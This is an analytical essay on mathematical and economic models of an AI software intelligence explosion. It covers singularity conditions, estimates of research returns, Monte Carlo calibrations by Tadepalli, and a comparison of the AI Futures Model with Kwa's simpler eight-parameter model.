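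Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold by asking whether a small extra gain in capability grows or shrinks over successive development cycles, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people one patient infects. His reproduction number is the gain that comes back through the loop divided by the rate at which research gets harder. For the delayed equation above, that number is λ/β, or r. It doesn't depend on the length of the delay, which only limits how fast the amplification can run.

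Burtsev also multiplies the gain by the fraction that survives testing, integration and deployment. A loop with r = 1.39 falls below the threshold if more than about 28% of the potential gain is lost in these steps.

His approximation for loops near the threshold makes it possible to work out what a delay costs. Without one, the growth rate g follows dg/dt = (λ − β) · g². With a delay it follows, roughly,

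dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²/(1 + λ · D · g)

Take λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and software that triples every year at the start, the case in which the undelayed equation becomes infinite after 9.1 years. The years until the growth rate reaches a given multiple of its starting value are:

| Growth rate (start = 1) | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 11 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 13 |
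| 32 | 8.8 | 14 |

The delay adds about a year to every doubling of the growth rate. This makes little difference early on, when a doubling takes more than four years, but it makes a large difference later. Without the delay, the improvement in software becomes infinite at 9.1 years. With it, software has improved a few hundred million-fold by then. The delayed loop reaches a trillionfold improvement after about 10.5 years, compared with 8.5 without the delay.

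The best defence of the condition is that, even with a delay of months, it still separates loops that accelerate from loops that slow down over the range between today's AI and the limits of the technology. That is all it has to do, since hardly anyone who uses these models believes growth will actually become infinite. This defence doesn't extend to the date of the singularity, because that date comes from the last stretch of the undelayed curve, which a minimum generation time changes most.

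### Time steps in a simulation

A simulation that moves forward in fixed steps has a minimum generation time, even if its author didn't intend one. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A = 1 at t = 0, the exact solution is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1. A program with steps of 0.1 adds 0.1 · A² at each step and gets 1.8, 4.3 and 6.1 at those times.

The program then continues past the singularity and gives finite values, about 20 at t = 1.2 and 70 trillion at t = 1.7. At t = 2.2 it reports infinity, but only because the result exceeds about 10^308, the limit of standard computer arithmetic, so that date doesn't come from the equation.

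If the modeller meant the loop to be continuous, all of this is numerical error, and shorter steps reveal it. With steps of 0.01, the value at t = 1 rises from 6.1 to about 30, and it keeps rising as the steps get shorter, whereas the value at t = 0.5 converges to 2. A value that never settles as the steps get shorter is a sign that the exact solution has already become infinite.

A better program shortens its time steps as growth speeds up. If each step lasts just long enough to raise A by 10%, the steps shrink by a constant factor, and infinitely many of them add up to 1.1 units of time. With 1% gains, they add up to 1.01. This method applies Ord's condition on generation times to the program's steps, and it locates the singularity well.

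If AI research really takes 0.1 units of time per generation, and each generation adds 0.1 · A², then 6.1 is the right answer at t = 1 and the refined program is wrong. A coarse approximation of continuous growth can produce the same curve, so a reader can't tell from the curve whether the steps represent real generations. A modeller who believes in a three-month delay should write it into the equations as a parameter, as Li and colleagues do, and then use steps much shorter than three months. The results should then change if the delay is halved, but stay almost the same if only the steps are.

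### What a finite record can't settle

The integral and the sum of generation times both cover an infinite range, so measurements over a limited range can't determine whether they are finite. Weak growth in one range can be offset by stronger growth in a later one, and strong growth by weaker growth. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, the returns observed so far can't confirm or rule out a coming singularity.

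Rising growth rates are not enough to produce a singularity either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would grow like e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every time t.

Ord still counts measured returns as evidence. If dA/dt rises by more than 1% when A rises by 1%, that is weak evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether this ratio is rising or falling, and at how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

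Even the easier question of whether growth is accelerating at all takes time to answer. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the original pace, and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at one known rate. If each improvement doubles software and cuts the expected wait for the next one by 24%, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of error needs eight or nine doublings to decide. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time to the singularity is left.

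### Singularities that come from the measure

The form of f also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Growth could therefore be super-exponential on one scale but not on another.

Ord shows that the test for a singularity is more robust than this. When A becomes infinite, log A becomes infinite on the same date. Two measures have the same singularities as long as neither can grow without bound while the other stays finite.

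Some natural measures fail that requirement. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per error is 10 now, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This curve is a hyperbola with a singularity, even though reliability only rose from 90% to 100% at a constant pace. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that exists only because of how someone chose to measure the system.

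Ord applies the point to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the tested kind at any length, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning, and other systems could still be far more capable. Ord has a similar worry about computing efficiency, the A in most takeoff models. Unlimited efficiency might not help much in fields where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

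### A claim to need no simulation at all

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose formula-based tests that an AI company could run on its own records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. They claim that these tests either certify safety or flag a real risk of runaway growth, without simulation.

The two central theorems are standard and correct. If capability I grows at a rate of at least a · I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)). For the software loop, this is the familiar date 1/((λ − β) · g0). If growth stays below a function for which Ord's integral test gives infinity, there is no singularity.

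Jafari and colleagues define AI capability through the logarithm of benchmark losses relative to an irreducible minimum loss. If losses can't fall below that minimum, capability has a fixed upper limit and can't become infinite under any conditions. For example, when today's loss is twice the minimum, capability can rise by at most 0.69.

Their main statistical test is whether p is above 1. Adding a constant to the capability scale changes p, although they say it doesn't. If capability grows exponentially, p is 1. If we add 1 to the scale, p is 2 at the point where the new measure equals 2. The same growth would therefore trigger a warning on the new scale but not on the original one.

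The paper also contains two simpler mistakes. When capability starts below the level at which fast growth sets in, the paper's bound on the date of the singularity is negative, which puts the singularity before the start. Its final decision rule divides by the available power and bandwidth where it should multiply, an error the paper warns about earlier.

In their one worked case, capital becomes infinite at a finite date, which makes accumulated growth infinite too. They conclude that capability stays finite up to and including that date if p is 1 or less, but this is wrong when p = 1. The logarithm of capability then rises at least as much as accumulated growth, so capability also becomes infinite.

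Jafari and colleagues use no data, and they leave out the discrete-time results and the details of the safety controls "for brevity". Their certificate of safety also requires estimating a growth function from past records and extending it to infinity, a step that Ord's argument rules out. Even the absence of a singularity would be weak evidence of safety. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

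## How well are the returns measured, and what does a Monte Carlo run add?

Whether a software loop explodes depends on the returns to research, r, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Both are hard to measure, and defensible choices about what to count give values of r from 0.1 to above 4.

### A ratio of two growth rates

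Let g be the continuous growth rate of software efficiency and g_R that of research input. On a balanced growth path, r is the ratio of the two, as in Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chips:

r = λ/β = g/g_R

The method assumes that g really was constant. If it wasn't, Jones's law adds another term:

r = g/g_R + (proportional change in g per year)/(β · g_R)

When g = 0.92, g_R = 0.86 and β = 0.5, r is 1.07 if g is steady, 1.30 if g has been rising by 10% a year, and 0.84 if it has been falling by 10% a year. Data on AI progress are far too noisy to distinguish these three cases.

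Short series make this worse, because software takes years to respond fully to a change in research effort. Suppose the true r is 1.2, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and research staff have long grown by 35% a year. Staff growth then jumps to 136% a year. Over the next three years, the ratio of software growth to staff growth averages 0.64, so a loop that would explode looks like one that would clearly fizzle. A similar jump happened at OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

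### The published estimates

Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r with several earlier ones. *Estimating idea production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), gives one for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives estimates for language models and computer vision. Davidson and Houlden based their central value on computer vision.

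| Source | Basis | Central r | Range | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 63% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 99% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 81% |
| Tadepalli | Several measures, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

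The last column treats each range as a 95% interval and assumes a bell curve for r in chess and for the logarithm of r in the others. The percentages describe only the uncertainty each source reports about its own data, so they can't all be right.

The chess figure describes how people improved game-playing programs in the past, which may have little bearing on language models. But it is the only central estimate below 1, so a forecaster who drops it removes the main evidence that growth would fizzle out.

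*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. If r instead matched the chess estimate, the pace would fall from the start.

### What counts as better software

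The loop depends on reducing the compute needed to run AI software, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on a fixed stock of chips. Most of the data concern the compute needed to train it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that training efficiency for language models doubles about every 8 months, and that the cost of running a model of given quality halves about every 4. Eth and Davidson use the midpoint, 6 months. If research input grows at 0.86 a year, r is 1.2 for a doubling time of 8 months, 2.4 for 4 months and 1.6 for 6 months.

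The 4-month figure is too fast because it is based on prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept a smaller profit. In *The price of progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of cheaper hardware from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions about 3.2-fold a year. Other researchers report raw price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

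Even the corrected figure may attribute to better algorithms some gains that came from more computing power. A company can use more compute in training to get a small model that performs like a large one. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, using ten to a hundred times as much training compute cuts running costs tenfold. With a fixed stock of chips, that extra compute would have to be taken from other uses.

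The same question about compute applies to training efficiency. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help only at large scale contributed a factor of 2,700 to this gain, leaving a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or a growth rate of 0.09 a year. Dividing this rate by 0.86 gives an r of 0.1.

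The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Let capability be min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A passes T, better algorithms have no effect until someone adds compute, so a software explosion on fixed hardware soon stalls. A modeller who had calibrated A on past data, when T was always growing, would not predict the stall.

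The appendix also offers a more optimistic reading. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that suit large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at the current scale and find plenty. This reading is untested, because no leading company has ever had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long.

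### What counts as research effort

The choice of input matters just as much. Headcount is the usual proxy because companies' staff numbers are roughly known, but it mixes researchers with salespeople and counts a new graduate the same as a senior scientist. The figure also depends on which people are counted. Tadepalli lists several options, and the table applies each to his central value for g, 0.92. The last column keeps his uncertainty about g and treats the input figure as exact.

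| Research input | Growth per year | r | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 | nearly 100% |
| Low end of Tadepalli's range | 0.64 | 1.44 | 82% |
| Software researchers, as Davidson and colleagues infer them | 0.74 | 1.24 | 70% |
| Staff of frontier AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 | 57% |
| Frontier staff and experiment compute together | 1.15 | 0.80 | 29% |

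The top row is hard to defend if most software progress comes from a few frontier companies, since the rest of the sector then hardly matters. Choosing between the bottom two rows is harder. Experiments are clearly an input to research, and compute takes about two thirds of research spending. Leaving compute out attributes to human effort progress that the extra experiments made possible. But if experiments count as an input, they also have to appear in the loop, where a fixed stock of chips would limit how many can be run.

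As a general rule, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. The rule follows from cost minimisation. A company that minimises costs shifts money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same research output whichever input it buys. At that point, an input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input grows by 1%.

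To apply the rule, one needs to know how much companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, and no company publishes this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, a continuous growth rate of 9.2 a year. If such systems had reached 5% of research spending, they would be adding 0.46 to the growth rate of research input. This alone would lower an estimate of r based on current software progress and current inputs from 1 to about 0.7. Older headcount data avoid the problem only because AI did so little of the research then.

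### Tadepalli's calibration

For an explosion, the efficiency returns and the capability returns must both exceed 1. Tadepalli expresses each as a ratio to the growth of research input, which he sets at 0.86.

For the efficiency part, he takes a weighted average of four growth rates. The cost of running models, net of hardware, gets half the weight because it is closest to the input the model requires. Training compute for language models, training compute for image classifiers and the scale-independent gains each get a sixth.

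| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent gains in language models | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 |

Three of the four rates draw on data that go back to 2012, while the staff figure mostly describes the years since 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier period, the ratio understates r. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in periods for the cost of running models, where the data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

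The capability part needs the rate at which the human share of research tasks shrinks, and nobody has a list of those tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k) once T is large. The capability returns are then

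k · s · g_h/((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, and s is the part of that growth that comes from software rather than extra compute. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes g_h 1.93. Tadepalli sets s to 0.46, k to 1.31 and σ to 0.61, and gets 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

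This estimate of k rests on very few tasks. METR has timed human professionals on 96 tasks, but only 15 took longer than four hours, the point at which Tadepalli begins his fit, and none took longer than 18.5. If the fit begins at one hour, k drops to 0.52. A set of real programming jobs gives a k of 1.87. The research projects that might hold back an explosion last for months, so the formula extends the curve well beyond the data.

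### 200,000 draws and a few lines of arithmetic

Tadepalli gives each of the six inputs a probability distribution and draws from them 200,000 times. The efficiency part of the condition holds in 56% of the draws, the capability part in 85%, and both in 49%.

The 56% follows from the median and the interval. If the logarithm of r has a bell-shaped distribution, its standard deviation is the logarithmic width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92:

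ln(2.52/0.45)/3.92 = 0.44

On a log scale, the median of 1.07 is ln(1.07) = 0.068 above the threshold, or 0.15 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, this gives a 56% chance of being above the threshold. For the capability part, the draws have a median of 2.01 and an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the same calculation gives 85%.

The arithmetic also works from the inputs, without the medians and intervals that the simulation produced. In logarithms, efficiency growth has a standard deviation of 0.40 and research input has one of 0.17. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so r has a standard deviation of √(0.40² + 0.17²), or 0.43, and the answer is again 56%. The capability part has five inputs, and the same calculation gives 86% instead of 85%.

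If the two parts were independent, both would hold in 0.56 × 0.85, or 48%, of the draws. But research input appears in both ratios, and slow growth in it raises both. This gives a correlation of about 0.1, which brings the result to 49%. The simulation's headline figure can therefore be calculated by hand from the table of inputs.

With 200,000 draws, the sampling error of the 49% figure is √(0.49 × 0.51/200,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The choice of inputs changes the result far more. If Tadepalli had weighted his four efficiency measures equally, the average growth rate would be 0.79, r would be 0.92, and the efficiency part would hold in 42% of draws instead of 56%.

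His way of combining the measures also hides how much they disagree. He averages the four rates and their individual uncertainties, so the resulting distribution leaves out the differences between the sources. The scale-independent rate of 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below the centre of a distribution it helped to set. If each draw instead picked one of the four measures at random, treating them as rival hypotheses, the efficiency part would hold in 57% of draws, almost the same as before, but about one draw in six would have an r near 0.1 and fizzle at once.

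For the capability part, the ranges matter more than the central values. The best-guess inputs give 3.45, but the median draw gives 2.01, because Tadepalli's ranges for σ and k both centre below his best guesses. He draws σ evenly from 0 to 0.83, so its midpoint is 0.42, while his best guess is 0.61. The range for k centres on about 1, while his best guess is 1.31. Tadepalli says that no estimate of σ exists for AI research, so a modeller can only pick a range, and that choice affects the result.

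Tadepalli describes the 49% as the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence, not as the probability of an explosion. He says data this noisy could not support a precise probability even if the model were literally true.

### What the simulation adds

The Monte Carlo run is most useful for ranking the unknowns. Tadepalli ranks them by how much of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input exactly. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance and learning research input would remove 11%, while k, σ, the software share and the growth of the time horizon would each remove 2% or less. Learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove only 24%.

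An explosion never occurs in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. This makes sense because the efficiency returns are close to the threshold, while the capability returns mostly are not. Nobody knows k to within a factor of three, but most values of k in the range satisfy the capability part anyway.

The 45% can also be approximated by hand. The normal approximation gives 46%, but it takes an integral rather than a single line of calculation. With six inputs and three kinds of distribution, a simulation is an easier way to get the whole ranking, and it also checks the tails for unexpected behavior. The joint probabilities would be much harder to approximate in a bigger model, where many conditions have to hold together and share several inputs.

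The ranking depends on the current estimates. If better data showed that r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill find for language models, the efficiency part would almost certainly hold. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from σ and k, which now rank near the bottom, and research on how long AI research tasks take would become far more valuable than another study of efficiency.

Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, where its returns are the lower of the two. This finding is more robust because research input is in the denominator of both ratios and cancels out when they are compared, so doubts about headcount don't affect it.

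Tadepalli concludes from this that a government could limit efficiency gains to prevent an explosion. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them down to the threshold. He adds that the required cut depends on how fast efficiency is growing. The cut would have to be 60% at the upper end of his interval, and none would be needed at the lower end.

### The charge of false precision

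The economist Robert Pindyck made a well-known version of this complaint about climate economics in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). Integrated assessment models join a model of the economy to one of the climate and estimate the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck called them "close to useless" for policy analysis. Their results depend largely on how heavily the modellers choose to discount the future and on the formula they choose for damage from warming, which has almost no theory or data behind it at high temperatures. Monte Carlo runs did not reassure him, because nobody knows the right distributions to draw from. He thought the models gave policymakers an illusion of knowledge, and later proposed relying more openly on expert judgement.

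John Weyant, who led Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, defended the models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017). He valued them more for showing how policies, technologies and costs interact than for any single number they produce. A model that gives a poor estimate of the exact harm from a tonne of carbon can still show that one policy achieves the same cut in emissions more cheaply than another.

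Both arguments apply to takeoff simulations. Pindyck's complaint about the damage formula applies closely to the curve of task lengths, because in both cases the data end before the region that determines the outcome. His complaint about distributions applies to σ. The 49% could therefore be criticised as falsely precise if anyone quoted it as a forecast, which Tadepalli does not. Weyant's defence applies to the ranking of unknowns, which researchers can use to decide what to measure next and which would still hold if the inputs were moderately wrong.

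Unlike a large climate model, the explosion condition is short enough that a reader who disagrees with an input can replace it and see the effect at once, without access to the code. Readers can also adjust for doubts about the model itself, which more draws can't capture. For example, Tadepalli leaves out the compute for experiments. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that experiments block a software explosion, whatever else happens, can multiply 49% by two thirds and get 33%. That change is more than a hundred times the sampling error.

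His model also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as only an efficiency gain on that task. If superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue matters more than this, the 49% is too low.

### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates describe how the loop would behave once AI does all or nearly all of the research. Two publications from September 2026 are about how strong the feedback is now.

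*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts numbers into its condition that the product of three factors must exceed 1. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, it estimates that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

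Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (ln(4)/16). The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

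The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper says, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey of technical workers, the reported gain was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would put the product at 0.14 to 0.28. Staff time is also only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of the cost, as one estimate for model training suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises research output only about 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.19.

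In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. The labour-adjusted figure of 0.19 is within this range. Naam still expects very fast progress, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

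In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is where the 9% enters. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A strength below 1 today is compatible with an r above 1. While people still do part of the research, the software loop has a strength of only about f · r, the software term in the network condition, with f as AI's share of the research:

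| Share of research AI does | r = 0.83 (chess) | r = 1.07 (Tadepalli) | r = 1.89 (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.89 |

The 26% in the first row is Anthropic's own figure for August 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports it as the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the staff time they take, which may differ from what they contribute to progress. Taking that figure as given, the loop is well below the threshold today under all three values of r, so a low reading can't show which of them is right. AI would have to do 53% of the research to reach the threshold if r is 1.89, and 93% if r is 1.07. If r is 0.83, even full automation would not be enough.

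The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness changed quickly. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive, and the next 8 raised that to four times. The average would still be 9% per point, but 12% over the second half, which puts the strength at 0.8 instead of 0.56. According to the paper, the true figure has probably been rising.

Current trends in AI progress are a poor substitute for these measurements. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes two conflicting assessments. Naam sees no sign yet that progress is speeding up, while METR, using Anthropic's internal data, concluded that it sped up in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Both could be consistent with the same r. Even if r is 0.8, progress will speed up as AI takes over more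 of the research each month, until there is nothing left to take over. Conversely, Burtsev argues that a loop can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible.

The same article cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes β positive, which slows any loop, but that alone doesn't put r below 1. In semiconductors, ideas became much harder to find, and r was still about 5.

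## What is lost when a large simulation is cut down to a few parameters?

Tadepalli's calculation has six uncertain inputs, few enough to check by hand. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the models behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has 33 parameters, and a server takes about a second to solve it for each set of values. With that many parameters, it is hard to see which ones produce the result. One way to find out is to remove some and see what changes.

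### A threshold inside the AI Futures Model

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training the best AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding at an AI company. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, determines how much each experiment is worth. Multiplying the two gives research effort, which drives software efficiency S through Jones's law:

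growth rate of S = research effort · S^(−β)

The first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace all the human coders at an AI company. The last is superintelligence, which is roughly an AI that, at nearly all remote work, outperforms the best human by twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional.

A large part of the model affects takeoff through a single number. The modellers predict when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which takes several parameters: how fast the horizon doubles now, whether later doublings come faster, and how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on another site, one of the modellers explains that these parameters serve only to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires. The modeller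 tested this by delaying the automated coder to about 2040 in two ways. Superintelligence arrived in March 2044 when the modeller changed how much faster each doubling gets, and in February 2044 when the modeller lengthened the current doubling time. In both cases, it arrived four years and two months after the automated coder. Someone interested only in takeoff could therefore replace the time-horizon part of the model with one number without losing anything.

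The model also has its own explosion condition. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If computing power is fixed and only taste improves, research effort is proportional to S^m, and so

growth rate of S = constant · S^(m−β)

Growth explodes if m/β exceeds 1. This is the single-loop condition r > 1, with m in the place of λ. AI Futures Project calls the explosive case a taste-only singularity, and describes it by how much longer or shorter each doubling of research speed takes than the one before. That ratio is

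b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, which makes m/β about 0.79 and b about 1.2. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes 20% longer than the last, and taste alone does not produce an explosion. At this value of m, research speed doubles only once for every four doublings of software efficiency, so the slowdown per doubling of software efficiency is about 5%.

In 38% of the simulated cases the doublings get faster, so a taste-only singularity occurs. As in the single loop, that share depends only on the distributions of the two exponents. It is a poor guide to how fast takeoff is, since some runs without a singularity are also fast, mostly because computing power keeps growing. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years. Lifland's own estimate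 is 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which are the loops that the network condition adds.

The condition can't capture the link between early and fast takeoffs. In the older AI 2027 model, the median b was 0.7. In the simulation, b falls below that in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. Part of this link comes from the model's structure, since some parameters strengthen automation both before and after that milestone. The rest comes from correlations the modellers put in by hand between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, doubts that the link is real. He suspects a later takeoff might be faster, because far more computing power would have built up by then.

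### Eight parameters in place of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a much smaller version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected to how much the larger model depends on the time horizon. According to Kwa, changing only the parameter for whether horizon doublings speed up could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

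Kwa drops the time horizon and research taste, and treats coding and the rest of AI research as one pool of tasks. Let f be the share of those tasks that AI can do, L the human staff and C the computing power. His equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C · S/E)^v

The first equation is Jones's law with two inputs, where α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing power. People do only the tasks AI can't, so if AI can do 90% of the work, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The second equation is the logistic curve rewritten as odds, where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks and v is how quickly further gains turn into automation.

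Kwa derived his ranges from other models and from asking around:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |

Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth slows gradually from 2030.

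The median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most runs, and software is at least a thousand times as efficient, with an upper end of ten million in the summary and a hundred million in the observations. Kwa wrote the note in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact dates.

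His version is still a simulation. He draws the parameters at random, solves the equations numerically and plots 40 of the resulting paths. But the equations are now small enough to show what the long run looks like. When effective compute is far above E, the share of tasks left to humans is close to (C · S/E)^(−v), which is Tadepalli's rule for shrinking the human share with v in the place of μ. With staff and computing power fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αv−β), and growth explodes only if

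αv/β > 1

Within Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v is at most 0.67 and β is at least 0.3, so the ratio can't exceed 0.78. At the midpoints it is 0.11. No run can produce a self-sustaining explosion. Kwa deliberately built the model this way as a conservative case.

The date can also be approximated by hand. At the midpoints, AI starts out doing 37.5% of the tasks, and getting to 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. Software and computing power together now grow 13-fold a year. At that pace the increase takes 5.7 years, which gives the autumn of 2031. The estimate is early because it ignores the slower growth of staff and chips after 2029. Stepping the midpoint case forward a year at a time corrects this and gives a date around the start of 2033:

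| Start of year | Share of tasks automated | Software efficiency (2026 = 1) | Current growth of software per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1 | 5-fold |
| 2029 | 88% | 80 | 4.3-fold |
| 2032 | 98% | 2,600 | 2.7-fold |
| 2035 | 99.6% | 44,000 | 2.5-fold |

A single nine-step path comes within a few months of the simulated median, and its figures for 2035 fall inside Kwa's ranges. On this path, research output is about 590 times as high in 2035 as in 2026. That increase, the result that sounds most like a takeoff, is mainly an extrapolation of spending on chips. More computing power accounts for a factor of 112, automation for a factor of 3 and more staff for the remaining 1.75.

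The larger model's taste loop has a strength of 0.79 in the median case, compared with 0.11 for the automation loop in Kwa's model, so leaving out taste removes most of the feedback. If Kwa's equation included both loops, their strengths would add. With the AI Futures value for β, 0.315, the automation loop has a strength of 0.24 and the total is 1.02, just above the threshold. This calculation mixes parameters from two models, and in the AI Futures Model extra coding eventually stops helping without more computing power for experiments. Still, removing one loop can change the long-run answer even when the other is too weak to matter much by itself. Kwa therefore presents his model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, and leaves the time from there to superintelligence to the larger model.

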